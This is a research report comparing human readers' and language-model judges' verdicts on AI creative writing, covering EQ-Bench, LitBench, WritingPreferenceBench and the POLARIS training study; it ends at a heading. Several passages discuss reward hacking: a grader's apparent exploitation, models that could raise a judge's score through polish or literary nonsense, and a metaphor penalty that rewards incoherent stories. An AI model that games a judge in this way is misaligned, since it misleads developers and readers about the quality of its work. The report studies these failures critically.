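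Readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, responded mainly to readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to thematic development, varied expression and the emotional course of the story. If current models are strongest in readable, polished prose, lay readers will tend to favour them and experts won't. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* gives some support to this premise, because its participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one.

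That assumption may help to explain a result in Sears and Weisberg's follow-up experiments, where 905 people read a human story and an AI story and guessed which was which. According to Il Foglio, they were right 52% of the time in one test but only 39% in the other, which is worse than chance. Readers in that test may well have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The two profiles are plausible, but the differences between them might partly reflect the texts or the questionnaires, because none of the five datasets had critics and lay readers judging the same texts. For example, business students rated film synopses on a seven-point scale, while critics and writers answered yes-or-no questions about the *New Yorker* stories and their AI counterparts. The method measures how much a feature matters to a reader, but not whether the reader wants more or less of it. The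 17 features also leave out ironic framing, allusions to other books and much else that critics discuss.

In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's study, experts and lay readers read the same pairs and answered the same questions, so it avoids the first of these problems and is better evidence that the two groups differ. Marco and colleagues offer a credible explanation for the difference.

### Whose preference should count?

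One view is that trained readers set the right standard for literary quality. They notice things that others miss, and in the 2025 study they agreed with each other far more than the lay readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues also describe their experts as people whose judgement shapes what gets published. Perhaps the best argument is that an expert who has read hundreds of ChatGPT stories can see that they repeat the same images and phrases, which no one can tell from reading a single story. If a model writes for millions of people, many of them will eventually have read that much of its work, so the expert's irritation may predict theirs.

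However, graduates of creative-writing programmes learn a particular taste, which they may mistake for quality in general. In this study they had also written the human excerpts, so they were judging work from their own profession, though nobody judged their own writing. Literary experience doesn't always make readers more discerning, either. In Sears and Weisberg's follow-up experiments, people who claimed expertise in fiction were no better than others at spotting the AI story, although people familiar with AI were.

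The opposing view is that writing should please the people it is for. Marco and colleagues treat differences between readers as information about taste and reject the idea that averaging everyone's ratings reveals a single true quality. If they are right, someone writing thrillers for commuters has no reason to consider a poetry tutor's opinion. Copyright law also gives this view a practical basis, because courts ask whether AI text could replace an author's work in a market where most buyers are lay readers.

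Lay readers barely agreed with one another about which excerpt was better, which complicates this position because "the audience" may be an average of people who want different things. Cameron Jones, a psychologist whom Il Foglio quotes, suggests that models learn to be an average, inoffensive figure who appeals to almost everyone. Readers can prefer such writing in a quick comparison of two short passages even if a book written that way would be no one's favourite.

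Anyone who treats readers' preferences as the standard also has to decide whether those readers should know who wrote the text. The people in Haverals and Martin's study leaned towards GPT-4 when blind, but not when they saw true labels. A company that sells stories openly written by AI should probably care about the labelled ratings, because its customers will know that AI wrote the stories. Blinded ratings are the right measure of whether training improved the prose itself.

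The two sides disagree about whose ratings to collect, so more ratings won't settle the dispute. Which readers to ask depends on the claim. Someone who says a model now writes better literature should have to convince expert readers, and someone who says customers will enjoy its bedtime stories should ask parents and children.

Suppose a model judge exactly reproduced the lay readers' verdicts in the 2025 study. It would choose the prompted AI excerpt in 57% of pairs, while the experts chose it in 27%. It would be a good judge of short passages if the standard is what the intended audience prefers and that audience resembles the lay readers. But by the standard of trained readers, it would often choose the worse text, even though its choices match those of hundreds of people.

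However, lay and expert readers may differ less about whether models have improved than about how good they are. When fine-tuned models replaced prompted ones, the AI's win rate for quality rose from 57% to 70% among lay readers and from 27% to 58% among experts. By the experts' standard, a judge that matched the lay readers would have overrated the prompted models and understated the gain from fine-tuning, but it would have been right that the fine-tuned models were better.

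But the models in that study learned from acclaimed authors' published sentences, which already had many of the qualities experts look for, and not from a judge's score. A model trained on the score of a judge that agrees with lay readers can raise that score through readability alone, and experts may give little credit for that.

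## Do creative-writing leaderboards rank models as blinded readers do?

On the evidence so far, creative-writing leaderboards match the rankings of blinded readers only loosely. A leaderboard scored by a model judge can probably separate strong models from weak ones, but its order among the leading models is much less reliable. Most of the evidence is indirect, because it comes from studies that tested judges on individual pairs of texts or on advertising ideas. Only one comparison below tests a leaderboard's judge against expert readers, and it comes from a company that sells human evaluation and published few details.

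### How EQ-Bench produces a ranking

EQ-Bench Creative Writing is one of several leaderboards run by Samuel Paech. Developers cite it as evidence that their models write well. xAI, for example, reported results on version 3 when it announced Grok 4.1.

Version 3 builds its ranking in four steps:

1. Each model writes three texts for each of 32 prompts, or 96 in all. The prompts aim at things models do badly, such as humour, romance, unusual narrators and keeping track of where people are in a room.
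2. A judge model scores each text on a rubric, which gives the model a provisional place in the ranking.
3. The judge compares the model's texts with those of models ranked nearby. On each criterion, it names a winner and gives a margin of one to five plus signs.
4. A program converts the margins into ratings with Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The comparisons continue until the ratings settle.

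Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, but in another description of version 3, that model's successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scores the texts on the rubric. Paech has probably changed the judge since version 3 began, and the two judges may rank models differently.

The project's About page, as quoted in Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*, warns that the judge may prefer its own writing, severely penalizes erotica, and probably has other biases of style and content that a given reader won't share.

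Paech has also tested judges, though not directly against people reading the same stories. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes an earlier test in which each candidate judge scored texts by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. The test measured how well those scores correlated with the models' EQ-Bench scores and with their ratings on LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbot answers. A high correlation with LMArena shows that a judge favours models people like to chat with, but doesn't show that it can recognise a good story.

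### Writers against the grader

In 2026, Surge AI published a rival leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, judged by people. The judges, who included professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors, made more than 5,000 blind comparisons between pairs of model responses. The prompts ranged from everyday requests, such as a bedtime story or an email to a landlord, to harder ones, such as a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry.

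Gemini 3 Flash came first, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In the POLARIS paper's judge-scored ranking, Gemini 3 Flash placed well below Claude Opus 4.6, even though Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. The prompts and the Claude versions differed, so the two rankings don't strictly contradict each other, but a developer would draw very different conclusions from them.

Surge AI also ran an EQ-Bench grader based on Claude 3.7 on some of the same pairs. In Surge's main example, the prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One response came from the model then ranked second on EQ-Bench, and the other came from Gemini 3 Flash. Several writers all preferred Gemini's story, but the grader strongly preferred the other. The table compares some of the grader's marks with one writer's comments on the story the grader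 preferred.

| Criterion | Grader's preference | Writer's comment on the rejected story |
|---|---|---|
| Character authenticity and insight | Rejected story, +++++ | Did fairly well at Brown's Southern, feminist voice |
| Instruction following | Rejected story, ++++ | Ends years after college, with a law degree and an ex-wife |
| Coherence | Rejected story, +++ | The closing paragraph mixes metaphors until it reads like gibberish |
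| Avoids poetic overload | Gemini's story, ++ | Four metaphors in the first five sentences |

The last row shows that the grader detected the overwriting and marked the story down on the rubric's criterion for it. It also gave Gemini one plus for avoiding verbosity. But it gave the overwritten story 28 plus signs across the other seven criteria, against Gemini's three. Even the maximum margin on both criteria Gemini won would have given Gemini only ten. A stricter penalty for metaphors would not have reversed this verdict, because the same prose seems to have raised the marks for character, originality and atmosphere, and perhaps for following instructions.

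Surge AI says the grader appears to have been reward-hacked. The story has the features one would expect from reward hacking, but a single text can't show how the model came to write this way. The model may never have been trained against a judge like this one.

A second example is a less fair test of EQ-Bench, because Paech wrote the rubric for fiction. A distraught mother wanted help with a text message, and the grader rated a stiff, formal reply higher even though it contradicted her account of who would keep the children. Its stated reasons included clear organisation, varied sentences and a richer "world and atmosphere", which are odd criteria for a text message. If everyday requests like this one make up much of the company's comparison, the result partly reflects the use of a fiction rubric on other kinds of writing.

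### What "as little as 43%" can mean

According to Surge AI, EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". A coin toss would agree half the time, so the scoring appears to do worse than chance.

However, "as little as" describes the worst of several results, and the company doesn't report the others. If the grader were no better than a coin toss and were checked on eight groups of 100 pairs, the lowest of the eight results would typically be about 43% by chance alone. A grader that does reasonably well on stories and badly on emails could produce the same minimum.

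The company also doesn't report how many pairs the figure is based on. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would run from roughly 33% to 53%, which includes the 50% expected by chance; with 1,000, it would run from 40% to 46%. The account of Hemingway-bench also omits the number of writers and prompts, and how close the top three models were. It states that EQ-Bench scores often correlate negatively with good creative writing and attributes this to "many frontier labs", but doesn't name a lab or give a correlation.

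Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it gains if developers lose faith in automatic graders. This matters for the 43%, which readers have to take on trust, but not for the college story, because readers can judge the writer's objections for themselves.

Even a well-documented figure for agreement on pairs wouldn't settle how well a leaderboard ranks models, because a leaderboard averages over many pairs. Imagine that readers prefer model X to model Y in 60% of pairs, and that a judge agrees with them 60% of the time, making its mistakes at random. The judge picks X in this share of pairs:

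0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

The judge would put X ahead only about two times in three over 96 comparisons, but it would almost never get the order wrong over 10,000. A poor judge can therefore rank models well, given enough comparisons.

More comparisons average out the judge's mistakes only if those mistakes are random. If the judge rates dense metaphor highly and Y writes that way, the mistakes mostly favour Y, and further comparisons make the wrong order look more certain. The 95% confidence intervals that EQ-Bench shows beside its emotional-intelligence ratings describe random error, so they can be very narrow around a rating that readers would reject. The college story looks like a systematic error, though one example can't show how common such errors are.

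### How well judges predict Reddit votes

Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks much better in LitBench, a test by Fein and colleagues that uses 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories. It agreed with human preferences on 73% of the pairs, behind only the trained reward models at 78%. DeepSeek-R1 agreed on 71%, GPT-4.1 on 70%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 58%.

Raw upvotes are a poor guide to quality, because stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes and longer ones may look more impressive. Fein and colleagues therefore dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals, and kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

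Cleaning the data made a large difference. A small reward model trained on about 1.03 million pairs without the length correction levelled off at 70% accuracy and usually preferred the longer story. Another, trained on 395,000 pairs assembled without accounting for posting times, levelled off at 65%. Models trained on the 43,827 cleaned pairs did better than both.

The remaining preferences still reflect popularity on one forum. When the team read 50 pairs closely, the winners often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, while many losers felt dry or confusing. Reddit's users also skew male, educated and middle-aged. They aren't blinded, since they can see the writer's username and often how many votes a story already has. Their votes may reward a familiar name or a joke posted at the right time.

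The judges' instructions may have had the same bias. The team tried six prompts and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. Three of the six asked the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes, rather than which was better. A judge could do well on that task by picking the story that better matched Reddit's sense of humour.

LitBench also contains no AI writing, so the 73% doesn't measure how well a judge ranks AI writers. The team's study with crowd workers came closer because it used stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Claude's accuracy there fell to chance. The comparison somewhat favored the team's own reward model, though, because it used only the pairs on which that model was most confident, with no similar selection for Claude.

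### Why judges do worse on AI writing

Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested judges on pairs of texts written entirely by AI. Twenty models answered prompts in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy to slogans and meeting minutes. An automatic filter removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). A pair entered the benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by a point or more. The benchmark contains 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

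On these pairs, 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, barely above chance. Two of them were also tested on LitBench, and both scored far lower here.

| Judge | LitBench: human stories, Reddit votes | WritingPreferenceBench: AI texts, annotators (English) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% | 56.6% |

LitBench's ten judges averaged 67%, and the 14 in the newer study averaged about 55% in English, a gap of 11 or 12 points. The usual comparison of 73% with 53.9% overstates the drop because it sets LitBench's best judge against an average over two languages. The newer study's best English results were 68.7% for Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model, and 65.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some judges do partly match the annotators' preferences.

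The odd categories don't explain the gap, since the judges averaged 53% on English fiction alone. Disagreement among the annotators can't be the main reason either. One reward model matched their choices 81.8% of the time, which would not have been possible if those choices were mostly noise.

Ying and colleagues' explanation is plausible but fits the Reddit data badly. They argue that reward models and judges mainly learn to detect errors, and fail once the errors are gone. But Fein and colleagues found bad grammar and incoherence only occasionally among the losing stories, and their judges still did fairly well. A better explanation may be that human stories differ in more ways. A judge doesn't need fine literary taste to tell a funny writer from a dull one. Two competent AI stories for the same prompt are likely to differ less in such obvious ways, and both have the polish that judges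 favor. Claude's failure on the GPT stories fits this account, although that study also used different readers.

The results for reward models call for more caution. Ordinary ones, which give each text a single score, averaged 52.7%, but the paper tested only four, and none had been trained on LitBench's story preferences. One was AceMath, which Nvidia built to score mathematics. In seven of the eight genres, its English results are identical to those of another of the four, which suggests a copying error in the paper.

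Only one reasoning reward model scored 81.8%, and only in English; it scored 73.3% in Chinese. In English, the other two reasoning models scored 56.8% and 62.5%, and the best ordinary reward model scored 62.6%. Writing out an analysis before choosing may help, as it did with the screenwriters' preferences described earlier, but the reasoning models' English scores ranged from 56.8% to 81.8%, so something else matters at least as much.

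A judge or reward model that favours longer texts could gain some accuracy on these pairs without recognising better writing. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this difference, though the medians also differ, at 962 words against 792.

These AI-written pairs are more relevant to leaderboards than LitBench is, because leaderboard judges compare AI-written texts. They suggest that the choice of judge matters a great deal, and that a judge's success on human-written stories is a poor reason to choose it.

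### Advertising professionals and the same rubric

The closest thing to an independent check of EQ-Bench's criteria is a study of advertising ideas. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, had 678 people who work in advertising, marketing or strategy compare pairs of responses by 16 models. The responses were either insights of under ten words about a brand's customers or product, or campaign ideas of under 50 words, some of which had to be "wild". The participants gave 11,012 verdicts without a rubric and saw the models' names only after choosing.

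Three judge models then compared the same pairs. Bhat and colleagues gave them three different sets of instructions, one adapted from EQ-Bench, and showed every pair in both orders. They counted a pair as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order. The table gives the rank correlation between the professionals' ranking and each judge's ranking under the EQ-Bench instructions. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

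| Task | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Wild ideas | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Insights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

Under the other two sets of instructions, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.60. With only 16 models, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and five of the 27 did. None was negative, so the study does not support the claim that EQ-Bench's criteria reverse human preferences. But the study used different judge models and very short texts, and a judge has little chance to reward overwriting in a 50-word campaign idea.

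Bhat and colleagues conclude that language-model judges can't replace expert review. Their data support a slightly weaker conclusion, because the professionals barely separated the models. The top model would beat the bottom one in only 61% of comparisons, a difference of about 78 Elo points. Neighbouring models were nearly equal, so a second panel of professionals would also have ranked them somewhat differently. American participants, for instance, ranked OpenAI's o3 higher than British and Australian participants did. A fair standard for the judges would be how well half of the professionals could predict the other half's ranking.

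The judges often ranked o3 near the top, possibly because they favor clear, confident structure. A developer choosing among these models could reasonably ignore small differences in either ranking and choose by price or speed.

### What crowd votes add

LMArena ranks models by public vote instead of using a model judge. A visitor types a request, reads two anonymous answers and votes for one before learning which models wrote them. Voters are therefore blinded, and unlike EQ-Bench's judge or a hired expert, they judge answers to their own requests. The site has collected millions of votes, so random error in its ratings is small.

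But volunteers may not read very carefully. Surge AI says users often spend only seconds on a comparison, and that this favours confident prose, neat formatting and punchy phrases. It describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair, an inconsistency that someone skimming would easily miss. The company has the same commercial interest here as in its criticism of EQ-Bench, and it gives no data on reading times. Still, careless reading is likely on any site that asks volunteers to read two long stories.

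Votes can also depend on things unrelated to the prose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing crowd ranking that adjusts its ratings for a response's length, Markdown formatting and loading time. Such adjustments work for influences that a program can measure, but they can't show how a voter would have judged a response after reading to the end.

Crowd votes are therefore most informative about short pieces that people read once, such as a toast or a birthday poem, because the first impression is most of what the reader gets. They are much less informative about long stories, and an overall chatbot rating is even less informative because it also reflects answers to questions about code, travel and homework.

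## What do judges reward that readers do not?

Judges seem to reward literary effects and detail for their own sake, while readers care more about whether the effects make sense together and whether the story surprises them. The evidence is uneven, and the reasons are still mostly conjecture. Some judges give high marks to nonsense that sounds literary, and one judge's creativity scores followed the amount of detail in a story more closely than anything else.

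### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how nonsensical a text can become while a model still praises it. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026, describes his method. Heilig started with three plain sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He had OpenAI's models rate each version's literary quality out of 10, and repeated the tests many times.

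The most extreme versions meant almost nothing. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ended with photons whispering prayers, and the models rated it highly. Heilig found this preference for nonsense in models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. It persisted when he turned on their reasoning modes. Nonsense also affected judgments that had nothing to do with style, since adding it to an argument could raise or lower the models' evaluation of the argument.

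AFP's report gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear, and the research had not yet been peer reviewed. The report also mentions no human ratings of the same sentences, which would be needed to show where readers and models disagree. The starting text is deliberately flat, and many people might rate it 2 out of 10 and give a strange line a 4. Readers' ratings would probably rise with the first few additions and fall once the text stopped making sense.

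Henry Shevlin, an AI researcher at Cambridge who wasn't involved, agreed that such phrases can short-circuit a model's judgment but doubted that people are so different. A dispute over a literary prize lends his doubt some support. The New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) attacks "The Serpent in the Grove", a Commonwealth Short Story Prize winner that the critic and many others suspected was written by AI. The article doesn't prove that, and the prize's organisers defended their judging. Whoever wrote it, a human jury chose a story in which, according to the critic, something hums or falls silent in almost every sentence and the similes match nothing a person could perceive.

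The weakness also predates GPT-5. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) gave models a task that psychologists had given to people, asking them to rate statements from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). Some versions of the prompt gave examples of impressive-sounding sentences, such as "The secret of the universe comprehends spiritual creativity", and explained that they had no meaning. The paper concluded that the models' ratings were too high.

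*Modeling Creativity* (2014) describes an even earlier case, which didn't involve a language model. An automatic scorer for a creativity test about a door gave credit for long and original answers but couldn't check whether they were appropriate. Long strings of random words linked to doors could therefore outscore the answers people had given. Any scorer that rewards unusual words without checking whether they fit will have this problem.

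### Did OpenAI train GPT-5 to please judges?

Heilig has suggested that GPT-5 writes strange prose because OpenAI trained it to produce text that other language models rate highly. His rating experiments support the claim that model judges favor such prose, but not the claim that training on their ratings shaped how GPT-5 writes. A model's writing and its ratings could both reflect preferences learned elsewhere, for example from its training data or from human raters.

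The effect lasted through several versions of GPT. Heilig warns that developers increasingly use models to judge other models, which could pass a bias from one version to the next. But the bias would also persist if OpenAI kept using the same data and methods.

OpenAI could largely settle the question by disclosing what reward it used for creative writing and whether the strange prose became more common as that reward rose. AFP's report includes no response from the company. Outsiders could test the general idea on an open-weight model by training one copy on a judge's scores and another on blinded readers' choices, using the same prompts. If only the first copy's writing becomes more nonsensical, and judges like it while readers don't, the hypothesis becomes much more plausible, though the test still wouldn't show what happened to GPT-5.

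A rival explanation is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a user of OpenAI's community forum complains of "light nonsense" in GPT-5's fiction. Most of the problems went away when the user switched to GPT-5-chat and set the temperature to 0. The comparison can't separate the causes, because the user changed both the model and the temperature, and GPT-5-chat would write only a few paragraphs. Temperature also can't explain why models gave high ratings to sentences Heilig wrote himself.

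After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had started to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The model might also have learned the phrases from his published account. Either way, a low score for an old phrase is no longer evidence that the bias has gone, so later tests need new phrases.

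### Detail, surprise and reputation

With ordinary stories, judges and readers seem to differ most clearly in what they rate as creative. Tutone and colleagues compared ratings of overall creativity with ratings on their ten other dimensions. Readers' creativity ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The Llama judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with elaboration and did not correlate with its scores for surprise. A judge like this would probably reward a writer for adding description to a predictable plot.

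Two features of the study could exaggerate the difference. The judge gave nearly every story close to 5 for creativity, so its correlations depend on the few stories that scored lower. Each reader also rated all eleven dimensions of a story together, and someone who enjoys a story tends to rate it higher on every dimension. The judge was less likely to do this because it rated each dimension in a separate request.

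In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge creative ideas. Taken together, the models treated 17 as important. These included every standard related to novelty but, of the five related to context (information outside the work itself), only credibility. Brand name, mass-market appeal and fashionability ranked near the bottom.

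A model may not score ideas by the standards it accepts, so the team also tested actual ratings. Three trained evaluators and the six models rated 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The correlation between the evaluators' ratings and the models' average was 0.50. Among individual models, the correlation was highest for GPT-4.1 mini (0.52) and Grok 4 Fast (0.49), which had accepted the most standards, and lowest for Claude and Gemini (both 0.41), which had accepted the fewest. This pattern rests on only six models.

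In a final experiment, 1,195 people and the same models rated descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some descriptions had one extra sentence about the product's context. That sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The gap came from sentences about brand, mass-market appeal and fashionability. People and models didn't differ detectably when the sentence was about social approval or credibility, so the experiment doesn't show that models ignore all social context.

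This can't explain why judges and blinded readers disagree about stories, because blinded readers don't know whether a story won a prize or came from a famous publisher. It could matter when readers choose real books, but even there the result may not carry over. In Haverals and Martin's study, models reacted to author labels far more strongly than people did, though a label that names the author may affect a model differently from a sentence about a product's popularity.

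### Why might judges overrate such prose?

One proposed explanation is that a rubric gives credit for every literary device, while readers tire of the devices as they accumulate. Suppose each metaphor earns one point for voice and one for imagery but loses half a point for overwriting, so that m metaphors add 1.5m points to the score. Suppose a reader's enjoyment instead changes by 2m − 0.25m², because each new metaphor adds less than the one before and eventually makes the text less enjoyable.

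| Metaphors | Rubric points | Reader's enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 |

Up to four metaphors, the rubric and this invented reader agree that more is better. They part only in denser writing.

The New Statesman critic complains about this kind of accumulation, and the overwritten story in Surge AI's example lost marks for its metaphors but gained more elsewhere. The purple prose that appeared when Rajendhran and colleagues trained models towards their rubric's merits is also consistent with this explanation. But Heilig's models gave a single mark out of 10, with no criteria to add up, so adding up marks can't be the whole explanation. A proper test would vary only the number of metaphors in a passage and compare rubric totals, single overall marks and readers' ratings.

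Fluent sentences might also hide a passage's incoherence from a language-model judge. In one POLARIS story about two girls at a burial mound, both blinded readers gave coherence 2 out of 5, while the automatic evaluation gave it 14 out of 20. Rajendhran and colleagues chose the story as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Judges do notice some incoherence. GPT-5.4's average coherence mark for the untrained Qwen3.5-9B fell from 10.1 out of 20 for stories of up to 4,000 words to 6.1 for requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words. If fluent prose makes judges miss anything, they are more likely to miss a contradictory detail than a story that stops making sense. This mechanism is still a conjecture with a few suggestive examples. Researchers could test it by planting contradictions in finished stories without changing the style, then measuring how far the judge's and the readers'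 marks drop.

Researchers have done more to test whether a judge favours text resembling its own, with mixed results. Tutone and colleagues used the same Llama model that had judged the stories to measure each story's perplexity, which is low when the model can easily predict the wording. Stories with higher perplexity tended to score lower on all eleven dimensions, even originality and novelty, where one would expect the opposite. That fits a preference for familiar prose, but it may partly reflect the judge's preference for AI stories, which tend to be more predictable than human ones.

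Readers also preferred predictable wording, but only weakly. Their ratings of effectiveness correlated with perplexity at −0.23, and their ratings of elaboration at −0.21. Such prose may appeal to both judges and readers because it is easier to read.

Heilig's results suggest the opposite. A phrase about an eschaton pooling beneath a fluorescent hum should be very hard to predict, yet GPT rated it highly. The Llama and GPT judges may reward different features, or such phrases may be more predictable to GPT than to other models because GPT writes them itself. Measuring the phrases' perplexity under both models would help decide between these explanations.

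A judge could favour its own model, its company's models or machine prose in general. The POLARIS paper offers some evidence against the first two biases. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash ranked its own stories below those of POLARIS-9B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Rajendhran and colleagues cite its rank below POLARIS-9B as evidence against self-preference, but they had trained POLARIS-9B on Gemini 3 Flash's scores, so that result partly reflects the training. The higher ranks of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are stronger evidence.

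The team then had Claude Sonnet 5 compare stories by five models, none of them made by Anthropic. Its ranking matched Gemini's except for two models that Gemini had rated almost equal, so the ranking probably didn't depend on one company's house style. This test couldn't detect a taste that all current language models share, which only human readers could reveal.

### A penalty for metaphor that rewarded broken stories

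If judges overrate metaphor, a developer might simply penalise it heavily. EQ-Bench Longform, a related test for longer stories, does this. Its judge marks six merits and six faults from 0 to 20, and the formula turns each fault mark r into a credit of 20 − r. Eleven of the twelve criteria count once. "Forced Poetry or Metaphor" counts five times, after this adjustment:

credit = 20 × ((20 − r)/20)^1.7

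Rajendhran and colleagues found that the formula badly overrated one of their models, a copy of Qwen3.5-9B trained to imitate human stories without a judge. This copy wrote worse than the original. When prompts asked for 1,000 to 2,000 words, its stories were almost four times too long. GPT-5.4 gave its stories 2.7 out of 20 for coherence and 19.5 for the fault "Amateurish". However, the stories had hardly any forced metaphors, which were another fault.

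The table shows how the two models earned their points.

| | Imitation-trained model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Six merits (out of 120) | 15.4 | 61.1 |
| Credit for avoiding five other faults (out of 100) | 28.2 | 38.3 |
| Credit for avoiding forced metaphor (out of 20) | 18.6 | 2.6 |
| Score with equal weights (out of 100) | 26.0 | 42.6 |
| Score with the standard formula (out of 100) | 41.9 | 32.2 |

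With equal weights, the imitation-trained model scores about 62 points out of 240 and the original 102. The standard formula raises the maximum to 320, of which the metaphor criterion can contribute 100. The imitation-trained model gets about 88 of those 100 points for using almost no metaphor, which is two-thirds of its total of 132 (41%). The original gets about 3, for a total of 102.5 (32%). The published scores are slightly higher, probably because the formula applies to each story before averaging.

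Even without the exponent of 1.7, the fivefold weight would put the broken model ahead, as would any weight above about 3.5 on these averages. The exponent also causes a problem for anyone who trains on this score, because it makes the reward largest for removing the last few metaphors from prose that is already plain. Lowering the metaphor mark by one point adds a little over two points to the original model's total but about eight to the imitation-trained model's.

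Rajendhran and colleagues weighted all twelve criteria equally instead. Across 18 models, this raised the correlation between EQ-Bench Longform scores and scores from their own rubric from 0.72 to 0.93. GPT-5.4 assigned both sets of scores, so the higher correlation shows that the two rubrics agree more closely, but not that either agrees with readers. No blinded readers rated the imitation-trained model, but few would be likely to prefer such incoherent stories.

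Equal weights also bring back some of the original problem. A story full of forced metaphors now loses at most 20 of 240 points for them, which it could recover with slightly higher marks for character, plot and emotion. A better formula might give credit for restraint only when the story is coherent. The POLARIS training reward already treats repetition similarly, shrinking a draft's credit for quality to zero as repetition increases.

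Penalizing faults caused trouble in POLARIS training too, because short drafts contain fewer sentences in which a judge can find mistakes and so could earn inflated scores. A heavy penalty for missing the requested length often made training unstable, so the team chose a gentler correction. It multiplies the reward by the square root of the draft's length as a share of the target, with a minimum factor of 0.15. This correction halves the reward for a draft a quarter as long as requested, and a separate length penalty can reduce it further.

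## When a model is trained on a judge's score, do blinded readers see the improvement?

In the few studies that had people read the results, readers preferred the new writing to the old. In the best-documented study, they seem to have seen a smaller improvement than the judge did. Blinded readers chose POLARIS-9B over the model it started from in 67.5% of comparisons, whereas the judge's ratings implied about 86%. It is fairly certain that the writing improved, but the estimate of how much comes from two readers and 20 prompts.

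### Training a small model on a judge's scores

Rajendhran and colleagues tested whether a small model could learn to write long stories without the specially trained reward models and large datasets that earlier projects used. They bought 100 short-story anthologies and used 1,388 of the stories, by 431 authors, none longer than 4,000 words. The stories had no prompts, so Gemini 3 Flash wrote one for each. It also invented a train of thought leading to each story, because the model being trained, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons before it writes.

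Each training step covered eight prompts. For each prompt, Gemini 3 Flash scored the model's five drafts and the published story on the POLARIS rubric. Drafts for the same prompt can get increasingly similar scores during training, which leaves the model little to learn from. The team hoped that including a better human story would keep the model improving. The run took 160 steps and about 48 hours on four GPUs, and cost just under $500 including the judge.

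For comparison, the team trained a second copy on six of its own drafts per prompt, with no human story. The team trained each version only once, so small differences between the two could be due to chance.

### The gain according to other judges

The writing models were trained to raise their scores from Gemini 3 Flash, so a higher score from it would prove little. Two other models therefore scored the writing after training. GPT-5.4 applied the training rubric and two EQ-Bench rubrics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored two broader tests, LongBench-Write and WritingBench.

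| Test | Original 9B model | Trained without human stories | POLARIS-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rubric, all lengths (maximum 108) | 18.5 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 42.8 |
| Training rubric, 8,000 to 12,000 words | −11.8 | 37.7 | 44.1 | 24.6 |
| EQ-Bench Longform, equal weights (out of 100) | 42.6 | 58.2 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| EQ-Bench Creative (out of 100) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 68.9 |
| LongBench-Write (out of 100) | 67.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 77.8 |
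| WritingBench, literature and arts (out of 10) | 6.8 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |

Every row shows a clear gain over the original. The human stories account for little of that gain, except at the longest lengths, where they added 6.4 points.

POLARIS-9B's lead over the model three times its size depends much more on the test. It leads by 9.3 points on the training rubric and 1.4 on EQ-Bench Creative, but scores slightly lower on WritingBench, which includes book reviews and biographies as well as fiction. On the training rubric, its lead also grows with length, from about 6 points for requests of up to 4,000 words to nearly 20 for the longest.

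### What the two readers found

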